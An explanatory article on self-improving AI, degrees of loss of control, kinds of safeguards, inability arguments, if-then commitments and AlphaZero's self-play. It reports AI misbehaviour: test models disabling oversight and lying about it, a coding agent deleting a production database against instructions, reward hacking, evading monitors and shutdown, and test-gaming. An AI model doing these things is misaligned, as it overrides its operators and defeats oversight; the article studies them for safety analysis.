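# Self-improving AI and when safety mechanisms become necessary

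## What self-improving AI is, and what losing control of it would mean

A self-improving AI system produces output that helps make it, or its successor, more capable. The output may be practice material that the system later learns from, a rewritten piece of its own software, or research that engineers use to build the next model. In recursive self-improvement, the most extreme form, each AI version designs and builds a more capable successor with little or no human work. Researchers have discussed this since the 1960s, often along with the worry that people will become unable to direct, correct or stop a system that changes faster than they can follow.

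### How the systems learn and act

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. In a network that handles images, the early layers may detect edges and the later ones faces. These features emerge in training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes, and nobody programs them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

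A language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text and produces text in reply. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, penalises bad ones, and adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works. In both cases, a model can score well while failing at what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

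An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as browsing the web, running code and editing files. It acts through its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. Both the model's weights and the scaffold can be changed. Changing the weights requires a training run, but changing the scaffold only requires editing ordinary code and text, which language models do well.

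### What people mean by self-improvement

Self-improvement can mean that a model learns from data it generates itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when the learning loop runs without continuous human correction and each round builds on the results of earlier ones. The loop may still use outside helpers, such as a separate program that marks the answers. Much current work meets only part of that standard. In one project the paper describes, a language model rated web pages for educational value, and its ratings were used to train a filter for choosing training text. Models trained on the filtered text scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad academic exam, than models trained on unfiltered text. The first model's judgement improved other models, but in a single step rather than over repeated rounds.

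An agent can also rewrite its own scaffold without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues distinguish such "self-evolving agents" from model improvement because the improvement is in how the agent uses tools, memory and feedback.

AI can improve the tools and hardware used in training by writing faster code, finding better algorithms and designing better chips. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have already found algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. These improvements benefit the next model, and people usually apply them to its training.

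The last meaning is designing a successor: choosing the data and the training method, running the experiments, and building the new model.

Only this last kind is fully recursive, and only if people do little of the work. A model that learns from exercises it generates gets better at them, but the training procedure its designers wrote does not change. An agent that rewrites its scaffold is partly recursive, because the rewritten agent makes the next rewrite, but it still runs on weights it did not make. Faster training code speeds up a cycle that people still run. Distillation, a related technique, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It spreads ability cheaply, but it cannot by itself improve the best models because it needs a stronger model to exist already.

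### Good's ultraintelligent machine

A classic statement of the recursive idea is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A writer for Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition.

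Good mostly favoured building the machine, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he allowed that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, a line that also appears in the later essay *Technological Singularity*. He considered the objection that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could instead improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment".

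Good's argument has two gaps. Even if a machine can design a better one, we still don't know how much better it will be or how long the next step will take, and Good did not address the mathematical question of whether gains compound or fade. His docility condition also covers only the first machine. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at, so the docility would have to survive every redesign.

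### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In mild cases, an agent briefly acts outside its permissions and someone stops it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research cite a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, though regaining control of it was simple.

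Stix and colleagues sort cases by how much harm is done and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. The dividing line between the two is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. These categories are rough, because the 130 works reviewed contained only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic loss, and a single economic estimate was used for both severity and persistence. The scheme also has no obvious place for a system that nobody could stop but that did little measurable damage.

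Official definitions differ in how severe a loss of control must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-improvement as a possible source. The wiped database arguably fits that wording, but not the 2026 definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which nobody controls the systems any longer and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their 2025 edition had "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues criticized for leaving it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count. Under the 2026 wording, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on the difference between "extremely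 costly" and "impossible", on the view that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction.

The severe end needs three things together, according to Bengio and colleagues:

- Ability. The system can plan and act on its own over long periods, deceive or evade the people and programs watching it, and keep running when someone tries to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to other machines.
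- Disposition. The system tends to use those abilities against human control. Someone may have told it to, or training may have gone slightly wrong. In one experiment researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
- Opportunity. People have put the system where it can do damage, with access to networks or computing power, permission to run code or spend money, and work that matters.

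This describes an active loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers a passive kind, in which people give up control without any system taking it. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction in a system with enough access could cause a disaster, whatever the system's disposition.

Some components of loss of control have already appeared in laboratory tests. In tests that Bengio and colleagues review, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Such tests cover the components separately, and the survey's judgement in February 2026 was that current systems posed no immediate risk of severe loss of control. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined similar conditions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), under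 the names means, motive and opportunity. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without human knowledge or permission. The two findings are compatible, because starting a small, hidden deployment is far short of becoming impossible to stop. But METR's finding is harder to dismiss than a laboratory demonstration, because it concerns agents that companies were actually using.

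Self-improvement can affect all three conditions at once. It raises ability by design. It can also shift disposition, because new training or new code may change behaviour unintentionally. The work often requires access to code, computing power and the training process, and that access is a large part of opportunity.

### Kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects, limits or reverses harmful behaviour by an AI system. Six kinds come up again and again:

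- Isolation keeps the system away from things it could damage. The usual form is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. It protects only as well as its walls hold, and useful work tends to need holes in them.
- Monitoring means that people, or other AI systems, watch what the system does and sometimes the written reasoning it produces on the way. Penalising bad reasoning can backfire: Bengio and colleagues warn that models may then learn to produce outputs that evade the monitor.
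- Tests before use look for dangerous abilities or tendencies while the system is still in the developer's hands. Models now regularly recognise when they are in a test, which weakens the result.
- Human approval makes certain actions wait for a person. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, so that fewer actions need approving in the first place.
- Shutdown and rollback stop a system and restore an earlier version. Rollback can undo a bad change to the system's code or weights. It cannot call back an email or a copy that has already left.
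- Limits on pace hold down how fast a system changes or how fast developers build the next one, so that the other five have time to work.

Self-improvement makes several of these safeguards less reliable. Test results describe only the version that was tested, and approval means little if the reviewer has an hour to check a week's worth of changes. People also disagree about whether developers should build safeguards before anyone has shown they are needed. Those who would wait usually rely on a claim about what the system cannot do.

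### The inability argument

The inability argument is that a system needs no special safeguard because it is not capable of the harm. For a weak system, this argument is sound and takes little effort to make. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what is needed to make it properly. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it. The team then devises proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans. The system must fail these tasks even after developers have trained it to succeed, and that training must reliably bring out any ability the system has. The red team must be roughly as inventive as the users and AI systems it stands in for. The system must also stay incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.

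A self-improving system violates that last premise by design, so a failed test supports the argument only until the next substantial change. After that, someone has to repeat the test or show that the change was too small to matter.

Other evidence can also defeat the argument, most clearly success on a proxy task. A new scaffold can do so too, if it lets the same model do what it failed to do before. *Safety Cases* treats this as a persistent difficulty, since a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a highly autonomous system could gain access for itself, which is a problem for any version of the argument that relies on the system lacking access.

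The harm may also turn out not to require the missing ability. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that such harm would require the model to have both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and proxy tasks indicated that it fell short. Outside reviewers disputed the premise about stealth in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In 2012 a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Neither incident required stealth, only privileged access and a failure of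 ordinary checks. Both were accidents that people stopped, so they are better evidence against the claim about severe harm than evidence of how anyone would permanently lose control. The reviewers also wanted such a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are working to add many of the abilities whose absence it depends on.

Companies still use the inability argument. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic rested one claim on its model's inability to undermine the company's alignment assessment, and another partly on limited capabilities in long software tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that developers would rely on inability for early systems, but that it was unlikely to be the main argument in the long run. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move on to control (the system could do harm, but the measures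 around it prevent that), then to trustworthiness (it could do harm, but it reliably behaves as intended), and eventually to relying on AI advisers that have earned trust. When an inability argument no longer holds, the system is not necessarily dangerous, but the case for its safety has to rest on some other safeguard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) supports this with a reworking of the DeepMind case, in which many objections that would defeat an argument from inability alone matter less once control measures also support the conclusion.

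### Four questions for any self-improving system

The label "self-improving" does not include the details that determine how far a system has moved from being too limited to be dangerous towards the severe end. Four questions identify these details.

1. What does the system change? It may be the weights, the scaffold, the training tools, or the whole design of a successor.
2. Who judges the change? Every self-improving system has some acceptance test, the check that decides whether a self-made change is kept. A fixed rule, a person, another model or the system itself may apply it, and reward hacking is a danger wherever the test can be fooled.
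3. What can the system reach outside its task? This is the question of opportunity: networks, money, other computers, its own monitoring.
4. Can people check the system as fast as it changes? If they cannot, tests go out of date and approval turns into a formality.

Good's imagined machine is the most extreme case on all four questions. It changes everything about itself, including the principles of its design, and only the machine is clever enough to judge the result. It can acquire new equipment, and human intelligence is "left far behind". Under these conditions, the only safeguard Good had left was the machine's docility.

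## The case for building safeguards early and the case for waiting

A developer who builds a safeguard before any system needs it may waste the effort, and one who waits may finish too late. People who favour starting early usually reason in five steps:

1. AI systems may gain abilities that would let them escape human control.
2. No clear warning may come before they do.
3. Safeguards have a lead time: developers need months or years to build and test one before anyone can rely on it.
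4. Work done on today's weaker systems will still be useful on stronger ones.
5. The cost of that work is small beside the harm it could prevent.

The argument needs all five steps. Waiting is the better policy if, for example, an unmistakable warning would arrive years ahead, or if today's work would be useless on future systems. People who favor waiting rarely reject all of the steps, and the one they reject has changed as AI has improved.

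### Overpopulation on Mars

In the mid-2010s the usual objection was that dangerous AI was too remote to think about. The best-known version came from Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he saw no "realistic path" to catastrophe from the systems he worked on. At a conference in March 2016 he compared worrying about killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that people had not even landed on Mars yet. He told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017) that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become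 sentient, if it ever did, and that talk of evil AI distracted people from job losses.

That timescale was for sentience. Loss of control requires a system to have the ability, disposition and opportunity to undermine human control, and it could have all three without being sentient.

The Mars comparison also implies that there is nothing useful to do yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, retells this example in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He adds that anyone who proposed doing nothing for now should have a schedule ready, showing what to start and how long before the landing to start it.

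Russell's example shows that a threat being far off does not justify doing nothing, but it does not show that any threat is coming. It assumes that the telescopes have already found the ship, and Ng's point was that nobody had seen one. The Mars comparison is also weak, because it describes a problem where waiting does little harm. A Martian population would grow slowly enough to count, and the settlers could respond quickly once crowding began.

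It is much harder to argue that self-improving AI is remote than it was a decade ago, when Ng called AI "still very limited". In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, that he had worked out with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the announcement alongside a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves.

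*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed current case for waiting. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but divide the path to loss of control into two steps: greater capability may give a system more power over its surroundings, and a powerful system may then act against people. They argue that researchers who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and try to make powerful systems well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, which they think requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic laws. They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity is, and expect it to transform society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes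 have serious consequences.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace. Some of the most important are AI companies, which use their newest models immediately and face little regulation. This is a strong reply for self-improvement, which takes place inside those companies and does not depend on adoption by hospitals or banks. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI's role in building AI would grow gradually, with no single moment when recursion arrives. The AI Futures Project agreed, but argued that gradual growth can still be dangerously fast.

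In later remarks that O'Reilly published, Narayanan, one of the best-known advocates of patience, did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the slow spread of technology. In a September 2026 note, he still saw no intelligence explosion close at hand. He expected people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and he called this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. But he singled out "full RSI", meaning fully recursive self-improvement, as a development that would call for a different response because it can break that balance. He thought it a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. The two statements are compatible because the first is about how fast society changes and the second is about who controls the research.

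### Whether a warning would come first

Yudkowsky argues in an essay that people cannot count on a clear signal that would let them wait safely. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke began to fill the room. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone acted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference acted only 10% of the time. Each person glanced at the others to see whether the smoke was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

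Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people respond to it because everyone hears it at once, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects plenty of evidence that artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking, is approaching, but no shared signal that lets people act on that evidence without looking foolish.

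Yudkowsky also cites past inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Two famous surprises don't show how often experts are surprised, and Yudkowsky concedes that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. He claims that the forecast feels the same to the forecaster whether it is right or wrong, because it mostly reflects not yet seeing how to do the thing.

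At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had just agreed that general AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One was confident that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%.

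Both camps agree that milestones do little to settle the debate. Yudkowsky says that when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess did not need general intelligence, and that anyone can say the same of the next milestone. He concludes that no sign will ever produce agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits. Language models can arguably pass the Turing test, which was the field's great goal for decades, but passing it has turned out to mean less than people expected. They conclude that benchmarks encourage overoptimism about progress. If both are right, a policy of waiting for an agreed milestone before building safeguards could delay them forever.

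Control over AI may slip away slowly, which is the main reason to expect a usable warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, consider gradual loss the most likely kind. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and watch for them. Their list has seven signs, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. Their warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 4 includes measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

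According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven signs have already appeared. That counts against any claim that the danger must come without warning. It also fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since the signs are visible and people still dispute what they mean.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma alone does not favour either course, but the case for acting early is stronger when a safeguard takes a long time to build.

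### How lead time sets the starting date

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and test, and the ability it guards against is 18 months away at the current pace of progress. If work starts today, the safeguard will be ready 6 months early. Now suppose AI begins to speed up AI research and doubles the pace of progress, an acceleration factor of 2. The ability then arrives in 9 months, but the safeguard still takes 12, so it is 3 months late.

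If the ability is D months away at the old pace, the safeguard takes L months and the acceleration factor is a, the margin is:

margin = D/a − L

The margin reaches zero when a equals D/L, which is 1.5 here, so a speed-up of only 50% uses up all six months. By the same formula, work has to begin no later than when the ability is a × L months away at the old pace. That is 12 months if the pace stays the same and 24 if it doubles. If it doubles, a team that started when the old trend put the ability a year away would finish six months late.

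AI may speed up the safety work as well. To be on time after the pace of progress doubles, the team in the example has to finish in 9 months. Suppose half of its 12 months is coding and analysis, which AI makes twice as fast, and the other half is hiring, outside review and trials, which AI cannot speed up. The total is then 3 + 6 = 9 months. If AI can speed up only a third of the work, the total is 2 + 8 = 10 months, and the safeguard is a month late.

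Real lead times are harder to estimate. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of safeguards before the models that would need them. Karnofsky also observed that nobody knew how to make models refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing nearly everything, and that nothing guaranteed a solution by any particular date. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take far longer, requiring many years of slower development even if AI helps with the research. Nobody can check that estimate against past projects, because no one has built such a safeguard before. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety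 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), called the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

For many safeguards, though, the lead time may be short. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that engineers already have fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it at a preset limit. Security engineers already limit programs to the permissions they need, a rule called "least privilege", and designers know how to make actions reversible. Restricted permissions alone might well have stopped the coding system that wiped a production database. Whether such methods would be enough for much stronger systems depends on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help.

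### Whether early work carries over

An early safeguard helps only if it suits the system that eventually arrives. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe past measures that did not suit the technology they governed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed backdoors that would always let it read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

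Recursion makes it less likely that safeguards built early will fit later systems. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain observes that each AI might also be asked to refine what counts as "better" for the next one, so AIs a few generations later could be very different from the originals. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, for instance, would be useless if a later model stopped writing its reasoning down.

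Other safeguards depend less on how a system works inside. Karnofsky's example is strong security for a model's weights, which helps against many threats and plausibly against some that nobody has thought of. Isolation and restricted permissions are similar. The two misfires that Kapoor and Narayanan describe were restrictions on what people could publish or sell. They are weaker evidence about sandboxes and monitoring tools, which a developer can revise without new legislation.

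Karnofsky accepts that many current tests and safeguards may look ill-conceived in another year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he proposes treating risk management as companies treat their products, by releasing an imperfect version early and improving it. On that view, the experience of building and testing the first version may remain useful even if that version is discarded. To test whether an early safeguard lasts, researchers can install it in a self-improving system, let the system change itself, and check whether the safeguard still works.

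### What early action costs

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues, for example, that an AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help researchers design a vaccine against it, and that a ban would prevent both. The same goes for tools against asteroid strikes, climate change and famine.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that controls on AI would be hard to enforce. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was feasible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading models within months. Controls would therefore have to keep expanding, from chips to published models and perhaps to research itself.

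Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes paying people to report software flaws, strengthening the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help wherever an attack comes from, but they argue for them mainly as protection against people who misuse AI. A well-defended power grid would also be harder for a runaway system to break into, but it would not help anyone regain control of that system.

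One way to weigh these costs is a break-even rule, under which early action is worthwhile if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the harm that early action would avoid, exceeds the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that early action would avoid $100 billion of harm. A better sandbox would cost $2 billion, while a long pause in development would cost $15 billion in delayed benefits.

| Probability of the harm | Expected harm avoided | Net gain from the sandbox | Net gain from the pause |
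|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | −$1 billion | −$14 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | +$3 billion | −$10 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | +$8 billion | −$5 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | +$18 billion | +$5 billion |

The sandbox breaks even at a probability of 2% and the pause at 15%. If each works only half the time, these figures double to 4% and 30%. Two people who agree that the probability is 10% can still disagree about the pause if they estimate its cost differently.

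Published estimates of the probability concern far greater harms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. For a harm that large, the rule would justify almost any measure at almost any probability, which is a good reason not to rely on it there. A 2024 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* argues that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Delay also carries a small chance of enormous harm if AI might prevent a pandemic.

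The rule is more useful for cheap safeguards against limited harms, where it can also be used to infer a probability from someone's opinion of a safeguard. For example, anyone who thinks the $2 billion sandbox is a waste of money must believe the probability is below 2%.

When people cannot agree on a probability, they tend to fall back on a default. Zittrain once championed the "procrastination principle" of going ahead first and dealing with problems as they appear. He credits it with the internet as we know it and with Wikipedia, but he is "much less certain of it with AI".

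### If-then commitments

A middle position is to decide now which safeguards a model will need if it reaches a given capability. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops developing it, until they are. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of roughly this kind.

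In his worked example, the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can give such advice, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting that advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

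People can support a conditional commitment without agreeing on when the danger will come. Those who expect it soon should see strong safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come should expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also gives a company a date to plan for, so it can schedule its preparations.

All this assumes that someone can measure how close a model is to the threshold. The ideal test would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but that is out of the question. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. They could also let novices message a human expert, see where the advice helps most, and use the transcripts to write quicker tests. When Karnofsky was writing, the most common tests were simple questions on biology and chemistry. These were easier than the real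 task, so a model that did badly on them was probably far from the threshold. Until a model does well, the case for leaving the safeguard out is an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to help a novice build the weapon.

A low score can mislead if the testers used poor prompts or too few tools, and a high score may only reflect memorised answers. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when a model nears the threshold. But safeguards take months to build, and testers measure the buffer in ability, not time. If the pace of progress doubles, a buffer that would have lasted 18 months lasts only 9, so a developer of self-improving systems needs to measure how fast its models are improving as well as how close they are to the threshold.

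Measurement has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models, besides recognising tests, now more often exploit loopholes in them. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is more cautious than waiting for proof that a model is dangerous.

If-then commitments also work only if someone keeps them. Karnofsky expects voluntary commitments to give way under commercial pressure in the long run, and thinks regulation will have to replace them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments people would have written in 2020, such as a rule to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies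 should therefore pause. Nobody made those commitments, and hindsight makes it easy to pick lines that AI has since crossed. But the example shows why a useful threshold has to name a test and a score, since people can argue for years about whether behaviour looks deceptive.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to fire alarms largely because they have practised drills since childhood. An if-then commitment could work similarly, by settling the response before anyone has to decide whether a warning sign is serious.

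Narayanan's proposal to regulate fully recursive self-improvement is also conditional, but its condition concerns how a company develops AI. An inspector could ask where people still make decisions in the research process, and a model could not hide the answer by underperforming on a test. It would still be difficult to tell real oversight from a formality. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that approval often becomes a formality when a person has to approve every action of an AI system.

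## AlphaZero and language models that set their own exercises

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, and within a day of training it played each game better than any person. AlphaZero was a self-improving system because it learned from its own games, but it needed no special safeguard. Language models can now learn in a similar way from exercises they write themselves, but the reasons AlphaZero was safe only partly apply to them.

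### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that comes down to four steps:

1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of how the game will end, v.
2. The search tries out 800 lines of play from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried. How often it visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has followed the moves some way to see where they lead.
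3. The program picks a move according to π and carries on, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The next games use the new weights.

A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. Step 4 works by reducing a single number, the loss:

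l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With an estimate of 0.9, the term would have been 0.01.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. Suppose the search assigns 70% to one move and 30% to another, while the network assigns 50% to each. The term is then −(0.7 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.5), or about 0.69. It falls to its minimum, about 0.61, when the network also assigns 70% and 30%.

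In the last term, θ stands for the network's weights and c is a constant. This term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and tested each one in a 100-game match against a leading program. The opponents were the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. In Go, the opponent was AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which had been trained for three days.

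| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games alone. In the matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the few lines worth following.

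### Why AlphaZero needed no special safeguard

AlphaZero changed only its own weights, while the search and training procedure its developers wrote stayed fixed. Its reward signal was perfectly accurate because the rules of chess define winning, so reward hacking was impossible.

AlphaZero also had no way to act outside the board. In chess, its network produces an estimate of the result and a probability for each of 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. An inability argument for AlphaZero is unusually durable because it depends on what the program can output and not on its skill, so even a thousand times more training would still have produced only chess moves.

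People could not check AlphaZero as fast as it changed, since it played about 1,400 games of chess a second during training. That did no harm, because the worst a bad update could do was lose games. DeepMind even removed a test that AlphaGo Zero had used, in which a new version of the network was adopted only if it won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero always used the latest version. Removing such a test would be a serious decision if the system were an agent with access to a company's servers.

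### The argument over fast progress

AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games a few months earlier, reviving an old argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a very rapid rise in one AI system's abilities. Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised parts and much accumulated knowledge, built by many companies. Yudkowsky expected a few good ideas about a system's basic design to matter much more.

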